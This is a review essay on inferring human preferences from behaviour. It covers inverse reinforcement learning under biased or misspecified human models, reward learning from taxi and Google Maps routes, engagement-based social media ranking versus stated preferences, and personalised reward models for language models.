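An observer can misunderstand people in many ways besides failing to account for temptation. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. An observer who doesn't know that people underestimate how long tasks take might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. An observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. A machine that believed this and tried to help might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

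Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, whom Shah and colleagues cite, warned in 2017 that a wrong model of the agent can lead to badly wrong inferences about its values. Part of their argument concerns missing information, as in the example of Ben and the misread label.

Long-term plans cause a different problem, because a false explanation can predict nearly every action. Suppose Ben studies a dull subject for 99 evenings and takes an exam on the hundredth day. One observer thinks he enjoys studying and gives studying a probability of 99% every day. Another correctly thinks he is preparing for the exam and gives the exam a probability of 99%, but slightly misjudges how he spreads the work and gives studying only 90% on the other days. By Bayes' rule, the hundred days of evidence favour the false explanation by about 126 to 1. If Ben does the same for a second exam, the ratio rises to about 16,000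 to 1.

The kind of data also matters. Companies often have brief records of many people, but an observer needs a long record of one person to follow a plan to its end, and population data can't easily replace that. One-day records of a thousand students may show that most of them study, but not what any of them is studying for.

An observer can predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong values. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day and wishes to stop. If he would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, the theory that he values smoking will predict his behaviour very well. Some would say he does prefer to smoke and is wrong about his own preferences. More records of him smoking won't settle that dispute, because both sides expect him to smoke.

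### When irrational behaviour reveals more

One response is to give the observer a richer model of how people choose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much this could help by simulating agents with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism, and the belief that one controls random events. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, and an experimenter who inferred it from what the person did or said could make the same mistakes the study was examining.

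Their simplest test used 20 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew exactly how the agent was biased. Every type of bias but one, when set to the right strength, revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception distorted how the agent weighed gains and losses. The researchers picked the most informative strength of each bias after seeing the results, so a typical bias may not help this much.

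A driving simulation shows why a bias can help an observer infer a driver's reward function. The driver approaches two cars in the next lane and has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars with all four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but tries to overtake by going off the road if it matters a lot.

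| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward function | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.696 nats |
| 5 | 44% | 0.562 nats |
| 7 | 25% | 0.004 nats |

The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the reported losses. With four equally likely possibilities, the observer starts at 25%, so it learned almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver.

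This advantage depends on knowing about the bias. When an observer treated the biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one small maze, a short-sighted agent took a nearby reward because it couldn't see a larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

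It was often enough for the observer to know the type of bias and guess its strength. An observer that used the wrong formula for short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is encouraging because psychologists know more about which biases people have than about how strong each one is in a particular person.

### Learning the biases from data

If nobody knows which biases a person has, the observer could try to learn them. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents in 14 × 14 mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They trained a neural network to predict what an agent will do, given a maze and a reward function, so that the network learns how the agent plans. The observer can then search for the reward function that makes the network's predictions match the agent's behaviour.

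The observer received 8,000 complete policies, each from a different maze. In one version, it was also given the rewards in 7,000 mazes and had to infer them in the other 1,000. In another, it was given none of the rewards, but its network had first learned to imitate a perfect planner.

The researchers used the inferred rewards to plan a route and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned. The table gives averages over six ways of planning. Some agents always chose the action that seemed best to them, while others sometimes chose worse ones at random.

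| How the observer models the agent | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to expect perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to expect Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the biases, with 7,000 known reward functions | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the biases, with no known reward functions | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes nearly perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

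Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. This is true for agents that made no random errors, where the exact calculation earned 96% even though five of the six types of agent planned in a biased way. But the calculation failed badly when agents also made random errors. Over all the agents, it averaged 72%, compared with 90% for the network that learned the biases with the help of known rewards. Learning the biases was therefore safer when the observer didn't know what kind of agent it was watching.

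To infer useful rewards, the network needed to start from the assumption that agents plan well. Without that start, and with no known rewards, planning with the inferred rewards earned only 3% of what was possible. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since behaviour alone can't separate a person's planning from their rewards. Yet for perfectly rational agents in rearranged mazes, this version predicted 72% of actions correctly. The version that started from the assumption predicted only 64%, but planning with its rewards earned 88.5% of what was possible. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have selected the one with much worse rewards.

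Such training also requires a lot of data about how the agent plans. The 8,000 policies would be an enormous amount of data to collect from one person. An observer could collect them from many people instead, but only if they all had the same biases. Shah and colleagues also assume that a person plans the same way in every maze, though they acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

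### Which mistakes each model can survive

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters which errors do serious harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies these errors for observers with unlimited data. An observer may need to know only which policies are best, or it may need to rank every policy correctly.

| The observer assumes | It still finds the best policies if | It still ranks all policies correctly if |
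|---|---|---|
| The agent is always optimal | There is no error at all | Never guaranteed, even without an error |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | The agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, in every state | Only β is wrong |
| The agent follows the maximum causal entropy model | Only the weight on randomness is wrong, or the error is of certain other kinds that are hard to describe | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

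An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality can therefore tolerate far more errors than one that assumes perfect optimality. It can even be quite wrong about how often people make each kind of mistake. But Ben's doughnut choices violate the condition in the table, because he usually chooses the worse option at the shop door.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead. Suppose Ben's discount factor γ is 0.5, and on Sundays he slightly prefers the café to the beach, by 1. An observer who thinks γ is 0.51 could explain this by assigning a reward of 509 to the walk to the beach and −1,000 to being there. At 0.51, the trip is worth 509 − 510 = −1, which fits his behaviour. But at his real γ of 0.5, the same rewards make the trip worth 509 − 500 = 9, so an observer who used them to plan Ben's Sunday would send him to the beach.

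*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. The inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, however small the observer's error in the discount factor γ or in the transition probabilities.

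They also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. This applies to any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality. For example, at β = 1, someone who prefers the beach to the café by 0.001 goes to the beach 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference goes there 49.975% of the time, so a slight miscount can lead the observer to infer the wrong preference. This mistake is nearly harmless because the person hardly cares. The rewards of 509 and −1,000 are more worrying, although an observer with a prior against huge rewards that almost cancel out would rarely infer them.

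### Do small errors stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They also prove that a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on changing the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

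Hong and colleagues prove that, under additional assumptions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model's predictions of behaviour. One assumption is that only one reward function fits the data best. Another, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the second assumption fails.

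The guarantee extends to errors in the discount factor γ, but the limit can be too loose to be useful. Suppose there are five actions, rewards go up to 1, and the observer thinks γ is 0.9 when it is 0.8. The formula then limits the average error in predicted behaviour to 50 nats, but an observer who gave all five actions equal probability could never be off by more than 1.6 nats.

The experiments are better evidence that moderate errors can be harmless. In three simulated mazes, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the predictions when the agent was short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had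 moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the observer's model match the players' behaviour more closely, the observer's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

This is one of the few tests with real human behaviour, but an easy one. The observer had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in more and more of the correct answer. They also combined all ten players into a single policy, so the result doesn't show how well an observer could allow for one player's particular mistakes.

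Skalse and Abate object that more than one reward function usually fits the data, and that it's unclear when strong log-concavity holds. The two groups' results are compatible. An observer who can assign any number to any action can invent large rewards that cancel out, but one who only has to find the position of a landing pad can't. How much a small error in the observer's model of people distorts the inferred reward therefore depends on how much the observer already knows about the reward's form. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then be among those that remain.

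An observer may also mistake the early errors of people who are still learning a task for preferences. Hong and colleagues simulated such players in Lunar Lander and again found that small errors in the model caused only small errors in the reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) mathematically study learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy approaches zero, and learners who gradually become Boltzmann-rational. For each kind, they prove either that certain methods of inferring the reward have guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible.

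### Staying uncertain and asking questions

An observer can guard against a wrong model of the person by considering several models. Evans and colleagues recommend this, and it is how the second observer of Ben's doughnuts avoided the mistake. It takes more data, because the observer has more explanations to rule out, and it fails if none of the models is right. A machine that acts on the inferred reward can also allow for the reward being wrong, for example by avoiding actions it couldn't undo.

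Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other sources of data. After 22 evenings, the second observer still thought it 82% likely that Ben preferred doughnuts. It could ask him in the morning, when both options are hours away and the shop isn't tempting him, where he would like to eat that evening. Suppose a café lover who gives in to temptation would say the café 90% of the time, and a doughnut lover would say it 10% of the time. If Ben says the café, the probability that he prefers it but gives in rises from 18% to 67%.

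An observer that asks people about their goals also needs a model of how they answer. If doughnut lovers say "the café" 60% of the time because it sounds healthier, the same answer raises the probability that Ben prefers the café only to 25%. An observer that wrongly assumes people answer honestly could ask every morning and become more confident in the wrong conclusion each time. But answers and purchases tend to mislead in different ways, so if Ben keeps saying "the café" and buying doughnuts, the observer has a reason to doubt its model of him.

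## Records from route planners and recommender systems

Route planners and recommender systems have more records of human behaviour than a laboratory could collect. Route planners' records are fairly easy to interpret, because drivers choose among known roads to reach a known destination. Records from recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or songs to offer a person next, are harder to interpret, because people may keep watching things they would rather not have watched.

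### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to learn why drivers prefer one route to another. They recorded the positions of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they had about 9,250 left. They used a fifth of these, roughly 1,850 trips, to estimate the reward function and the rest to test it.

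The road network had over 300,000 segments, but the reward function had only 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the feature weights were the same for every destination, so each trip helped to estimate the same few weights. The observer also knew the map and where each trip ended.

Given the start and end of a new trip, the learned reward function predicted a route that shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% when predicting the fastest route. At least 90% of the distance matched on 53.0% of trips, up from 43.1% with the fastest route.

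Part of the gain came from a better model of how drivers choose routes. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good. At the first junction, one road leads straight to the destination, and the other leads to a second junction where it splits in two. If an observer applies the Boltzmann rule at each junction, using the value of the best route along each road, the direct route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum-entropy IRL compares whole routes, so each gets a third. In Pittsburgh, the junction-by-junction model matched at least 90% of the distance on 50.4% of trips.

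### A hundred million trips

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million car, moped and scooter trips that people made within a two-week period while using the app's navigation. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

Learning rewards instead of a policy made this feasible, because a policy would need separate instructions for each of the 200 million possible destinations. A reward function needs only one number per link between road segments, and an ordinary route search can then find the best way to any destination.

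Barnes and colleagues compared reward functions of very different sizes in nine cities. The table shows how often each one predicted the exact route and how many parameters its worldwide version has.

| Reward function | Parameters | Car trips | Moped and scooter trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | none learned | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with penalties set by hand | none learned | 42.7% | 44.8% |
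| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A separate number for every road link | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus the separate numbers | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The largest reward function, trained for the whole world, predicted 49.6% of car trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with penalties. The researchers report this gain of 6.8 percentage points as a relative improvement of 15.9%. Their new algorithm beat the next best IRL method by only about 0.2 points in the nine cities.

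A weighted sum of features achieved over a third of the improvement on car trips in the nine cities. Most of the rest came from giving every road link its own parameter, which takes far more data. The 110 million trips cross road links about 11 billion times, or around 30 times for each of the 360 million parameters, and far fewer on quiet roads. The comparison varies the number of parameters but not the number of trips, so it doesn't show how few trips the smaller reward functions would have needed.

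### What the reward for a road stands for

Some of the 360 million numbers have little to do with what drivers want. One road in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed. The map wrongly listed the road as private property, so the route planner sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program could match their routes only by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although posts blocked it, and the program gave it a large negative reward.

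In both cases, the program treated an error in the environment data as a preference. Barnes and colleagues found these examples by looking for the largest rewards, so smaller rewards may reflect real tastes, such as a liking for pretty roads. The corrections still improve the predictions, but they don't better describe what people want. If someone corrected the map but not the reward, the road in Nottingham would look more attractive than it is.

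Neural networks make such errors harder to notice. Rawat and Rust describe a remedy by Liang and colleagues (2025), who train a simple choice model to reproduce a network's predictions and then read the preferences from the simple model's parameters. But if the network encodes a map error as a preference, the simple model is likely to do the same.

The platform also selects the routes in the Google Maps data, so they need not reveal what the population prefers, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL and imitation learning in transport. Suppose drivers like a motorway and a coast road equally, but the app suggests the motorway and 80% of them follow the suggestion. A Boltzmann observer with β at 1 would wrongly conclude that drivers value the motorway 1.4 units of reward more than the coast road.

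Taxi records have a similar problem, because a driver may choose a road to suit the passenger or the fare. The review concludes that a model Zhao and Liang fitted to taxi trips in Shanghai in 2023 has no "welfare-valid utility interpretation". This means the model's rewards can't be used to judge whether a change to the roads would make drivers better off.

Both the Pittsburgh and the Google Maps studies also pooled their drivers' data. Ziebart and colleagues call their result the taxi drivers' "collective utility function", and Google removed users' identities from its trips. If 60% of people take the motorway between two towns and 40% take the coast road, no single prediction for everyone can be right more than 60% of the time. More accurate predictions require data on individuals. In *Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2019) studied records from 17,877 taxis and found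 that each driver had their own preferences. Some tended to stay the same, but those connected with the driver's habits could change as the driver learned about the environment.

Ziebart and colleagues expected their method to be easy to personalise by observing a single user. With 22 features this is plausible, since someone who makes two trips a day produces 730 trips a year. But nobody could drive enough to provide evidence about 360 million road links, so a personal model of that size would have to estimate most of its parameters from other people's trips.

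### When people watch more than they want

A social media feed can collect hundreds of observations of one person in a day. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, platforms want to keep users entertained, but this goal is too general to determine which post to show next, so they rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it.

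In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that such systems predict behaviour, though their designers hope to identify preferences. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner, Ben, eats. If Ben absent-mindedly eats crisps whenever there are any, the pantry will keep buying them, even if he wishes it wouldn't.

Greed isn't needed to explain this mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, assume a platform that only wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Here is how their model works if Ben is scrolling through posts:

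1. With probability p, a post appeals to his impulsive side, and he goes on to the next one without thinking. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness".
2. Otherwise, his considered side decides whether to stay.
3. After each post, his considered side wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to him.

Until then, each post is worth v on average. Every post also costs him W, the value of what he could be doing instead. On average Ben wants to see 1/(1 − q) posts, and sees another p/(1 − p) before he gets away. The visit is therefore worth

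(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this is negative, his considered side doesn't open the app. The table gives invented examples with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts he wants | Posts he sees | Worth of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0% | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Better | 90% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Better and moreish | 90% | 80% | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Original but very moreish | 80% | 90% | 5 | 14 | 1 |
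| Original but even more moreish | 80% | 92% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which they show it to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. In such a test, people would stay longer whether Ben's platform had improved the original feed or made it very moreish, although in the second case the visit would be worth 90% less to them. If the platform then increased p a little further, Ben would suddenly stop visiting.

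Even infinitely many session lengths could not distinguish the "better and moreish" feed from the "original but very moreish" feed, although a visit is worth 16 in one case and 1 in the other. A session lasts for the time until the user's considered side wants to stop plus the time until the impulsive side lets them. The two feeds have the values of p and q swapped, which does not change the distribution of this total.

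Other kinds of data can distinguish the better and moreish feed from the very moreish one. Users could rate each session afterwards. Longer sessions would always get higher ratings on average with the better and moreish feed, but with the very moreish one, by the researchers' formula, ratings would peak at 9 posts and then fall. The platform could also insert breaks, since people who are there only on impulse are more likely to leave when interrupted. It could also count how many people come back, because a user's considered side decides whether to return.

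To interpret a break, the designer must already have an idea of how breaks affect people, and the researchers acknowledge that data alone can't supply this. They also assume that the user actually wants what their considered side prefers. This is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but it is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't provide assumptions of this kind.

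### What users say about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

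| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Tweet expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| User feels angry after reading it | +0.27 |
| User feels happy after reading it | +0.12 |

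If ratings followed a bell curve, these sizes would roughly mean that people rated a tweet picked by the algorithm above a recent tweet 52% of the time, and only 45% of the time among political tweets. Yet Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. By time spent, the algorithm worked, but by what people said they wanted, it hardly improved on showing the latest tweets.

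The comparison somewhat disadvantages the algorithm, because the recent tweets came from accounts that users had chosen and so already reflected their considered preferences. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only a single point in time.

The result with political tweets may be poor because people reply to posts they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) found that the algorithm of X, as Twitter is now called, amplified content that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. Democrats often replied to such posts to argue, and the researchers suggest that the algorithm learned from these replies to show them more such posts. They haven't yet tested this explanation with an experiment that could establish cause and effect. If it is right,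 the algorithm's error is a form of misspecification, and more angry replies make it worse.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own news feeds. These feeds were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds were, on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. However, people may pick more serious news for a researcher than they would want to read in everyday life.

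Asking people what they want doesn't reliably produce a better feed either. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them 40% of the time and a standard feed 38% of the time. They tended to either strongly like or strongly dislike the interview-based feed. *Compass* (2026) says that building a feed from scratch takes a lot of effort and loses the benefits of personalisation based on engagement.

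Milli and colleagues also reordered each participant's roughly 20 tweets by the participant's stated preferences. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. A feed that follows what people say they want may therefore confirm more of what they already believe. However, with only about 20 tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

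### Measuring engagement more precisely

Companies can now measure very small changes in behaviour. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes tests of a new ranking method at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The first test had over 20 million users in its treatment group. On the short-video feed, the method increased average watch time by 0.131%, or about five seconds per hour watched, and the share of users who returned each week by 0.021%.

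Under Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, the longer watch time could come from better videos or from ones that are harder to stop watching. The weekly return rate is better evidence that users benefited, because it depends more on deliberate choice. But the effect on the return rate was much smaller, and people can return out of habit.

Netflix has studied a different problem, which is that people might have watched a recommended film without the recommendation. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) reports 11 A/B tests in which the company removed rows of titles from its homepage and measured how much engagement fell. The researchers also estimated these losses from existing records, and the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the test results. This is good evidence that logged data can show what a recommendation causes people to watch, but it doesn't show whether they were glad they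 watched it.

The same question arises when researchers apply IRL to reading. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of serial fiction used the text of each chapter to describe the reader's state. If readers keep reading because a chapter ends on a cliffhanger, the method may infer that they value such chapters highly, even if they finish the story annoyed.

### Choices with many precedents

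Route planners and recommender systems mostly deal with choices that people have made many times before. When Barnes and colleagues tested the reward function for one region on trips in another, it did worse than the local one. They attribute this to local preferences, although differences in the roads and in map errors could also contribute. The numbers for individual road links can't be transferred at all, because each belongs to one link, so a new bypass would start without any.

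Models can generalise to some new cases within a familiar setting. Zhao and Liang's model of Shanghai taxis could predict routes to destinations that were not in its training data. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* treats this as evidence about new destinations, but not about other cities or new transport policies.

A feed constantly receives new posts, but the user's options stay much the same, such as replying, scrolling on or leaving. If the system misjudges a post, the reactions of the first few thousand viewers will quickly show how others are likely to respond. But a system advising Ben on whether to move his mother into a care home would have no earlier decisions of his about this to learn from, and he couldn't try each option a thousand times to see which he preferred.

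## How much must be known about one person

Ben's decision about the care home could depend on his mother's health, his work, his sister's plans and much else. An observer predicting it has to rely on what Ben chose in other circumstances, what other people chose, or what Ben says.

### Ten yes-or-no circumstances

The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from a study. Suppose Ben's preference can depend on ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether his mother can still cook or whether his sister lives nearby. These combine into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. If nothing learned in one case applies to another, the observer has to learn each case separately. Three consistent choices can be enough to decide between two known goals. At three choices per case, the observer needs 3,072 choices, which would take more than eight years at one choice a day.

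In practice it would take longer, because the cases wouldn't come up in turn. If they came up at random with equal probability, Ben would have to make about 12,000 choices before each had occurred three times.

The observer needs much less data if the cases resemble each other. Suppose each circumstance raises or lowers how much Ben wants the care home by a fixed amount. The observer then has to estimate only 11 numbers: a starting value and an amount for each of the ten circumstances. If each pair of circumstances can also have its own effect, the observer has to estimate 56 numbers. An observer who assumes 11 are enough when 56 are needed will make mistakes that more data can't correct.

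Other people's choices help in the same limited way. If a hundred people had identical preferences in every case, each would need to supply only about 31 choices. But if Ben agrees with them in only 90% of the cases, their choices give the wrong prediction for him in about 102 of the 1,024, and no one can tell from their data which ones. De Font-Reaulx thinks most human values depend on context in this way.

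### Describing a person with a few numbers

Much recent research on individual preferences is about which replies people want from language models. Developers train these models using a reward model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to want them, and they usually use the same reward model for everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give an example of the problem this causes. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, a model that always gives the first disappoints 49% of people.

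Two projects from 2024 laid the groundwork for personal reward models. For PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the replies. Variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, turns a few of a person's comparisons between replies into a list of numbers, which a shared reward model uses to score replies for that person.

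Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a simpler description. They assume that everyone judges replies by the same few qualities, such as brevity and formality, but gives them different weights:

reward = w₁ × quality₁ + w₂ × quality₂ + …

Suppose Ben's weights are 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for formality. A reply that scores 1 for brevity and 0 for formality has a reward of 1.5 for him, and one with the opposite scores has a reward of 0.5. The researchers assume that people choose between two replies by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so Ben would pick the brief reply 73% of the time.

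The method uses population data and individual data at different stages:

1. Many people compare pairs of replies. From their choices, a neural network learns the qualities and each person's weights together. Nobody has to name the qualities.
2. A new user compares some pairs. The program keeps the qualities fixed and estimates only this user's weights.
3. The language model produces replies that score well with these weights.

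A new user needs to make only 10 to 20 comparisons, because there are few weights to estimate. On data based on PRISM, allowing more than six qualities brought little improvement. In a test with simulated users, an AI judge preferred the personalised replies to the originals 77% of the time after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. VPL scored 78% after 5 but levelled off at 80%. Training a separate model for each user took about 25 times as much data to reach the same performance.

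Barreto and colleagues use nearly the same formula, and they also prove that, in the population data, more comparisons from the same people can't replace comparisons from more people. Their theorem limits how much worse a model may do on new people than on the training data. Suppose the model's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs between people with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 people in the training data and 95% confidence, the limit never falls below about 0.04, however many comparisons each person makes. With 10,000 people it can fall to about 0.003. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person, although a personalised model can hardly learn anyone's weights from a single comparison.

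They tested their model on simulated users who each liked or disliked each of 13 features of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons, it predicted a new user's choices about 70% of the time. Ten comparisons are too few to identify every user's full set of preferences. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that N comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᴺ users, so ten can distinguish at most 1,024, while 13 likes and dislikes allow 8,192.

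Two general-purpose language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than guessing when given the same ten comparisons. The simulated users had arbitrary combinations of tastes, so knowing what real people tend to like would have helped little.

### Testing personalised replies on real people

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which the program used to estimate their weights. They then each judged 15 pairs of replies, with one personalised reply and one ordinary reply from GPT-4o in each pair. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time, with a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points.

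Singh and colleagues use few-shot preference optimization, which trains a language model to take a user's earlier comparisons into account when it answers. They trained the model on simulated users and tested it on 50 real people with 11 questions. Its replies beat those of the original model 68% of the time, and those of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72% of the time.

These are good results for so little individual data, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from learning individual preferences. If nearly everyone likes short replies, a program that learns this from Ben's comparisons will please him more than the default does, but it would please his neighbour just as much. This effect was large in Singh and colleagues' tests with simulated users. Ordinary preference training, which ignores who the user is, produced replies that beat the original model's 72% of the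 time. Few-shot preference optimization raised this to 83%, so about two thirds of the improvement over an even split needed no individual data.

A stricter test compares a personalised model with a shared model that has also learned from many people's choices. The table shows how often each type of model predicted which of two replies or summaries a real person preferred.

| People | Comparisons from each person | Shared model | Best personalised model |
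|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM users (Ryan and colleagues) | Often 5–15 | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| Users of Chatbot Arena (Ryan and colleagues) | Often 5–15 | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| New users of Chatbot Arena (Xu and colleagues) | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| New judges of summaries of Reddit posts (Xu and colleagues) | A small set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Community Alignment users (Eldagla and colleagues) | About 135 | About 67% | About 67% |

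The first two rows come from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare replies from two unnamed language models. To make the test harder, the researchers kept only comparisons on which five AI judges disagreed. In their method, a language model writes a short description of the user from earlier choices. Adding this description to the shared model made no reliable difference. Three earlier personalised methods, including VPL, predicted only 54% to 58% of PRISM users' choices, but the shared model had the advantage of more training data.

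The descriptions were more useful to a language model that had not been trained on other users' choices. With a description and examples of earlier choices, its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 57% to 62%, or about 0.8 percentage points for each additional comparison. On PRISM, its accuracy was 54% without any information, and adding the user's age, country and other demographic details didn't raise it. Individual comparisons seem to help most when the observer has little population data about the same kind of choice.

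*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvements. Its program also predicts which replies the user would like from a large collection that nobody has judged, and trains on its high-confidence predictions. The shared model didn't receive these additional replies, so some of the program's advantage may have nothing to do with individual tastes. On Chatbot Arena, a similar personalised model without the additional replies scored 78.4%, almost the same as the shared model's 78.1%. On the Reddit summaries, however, two personalised models without them scored 68.4% and 69.8%, well above the shared model's 64.3%. This may be because the Reddit judges did the same task every time, so someone who liked detailed summaries could apply this taste to all of them, whereas people use a chatbot for many different things.

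The cleanest comparison of predictions with and without personal weights is in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026). It split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, then set the personal part to zero. On Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from five countries, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personal weights didn't improve predictions even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For people new to the program, adapting the weights to 5 comparisons made its predictions 1.2 points worse, and adapting them to 50 made no difference. The personal part didn't help on the PRISM dataset either.

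This result could mean that individual tastes hardly mattered, or that the method couldn't detect them. To test the method, Eldagla and colleagues built artificial users who often disagreed. One shared set of weights predicted 52% of their choices, and personal weights predicted 91%. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, the method detected that too. It would probably have detected strong and consistent differences between real users, but it could have missed differences that were weak or depended on the subject of the conversation.

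*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a similar finding from a different task, picking a text for a user. For several trained methods, giving each user someone else's settings changed the quality of the chosen texts by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

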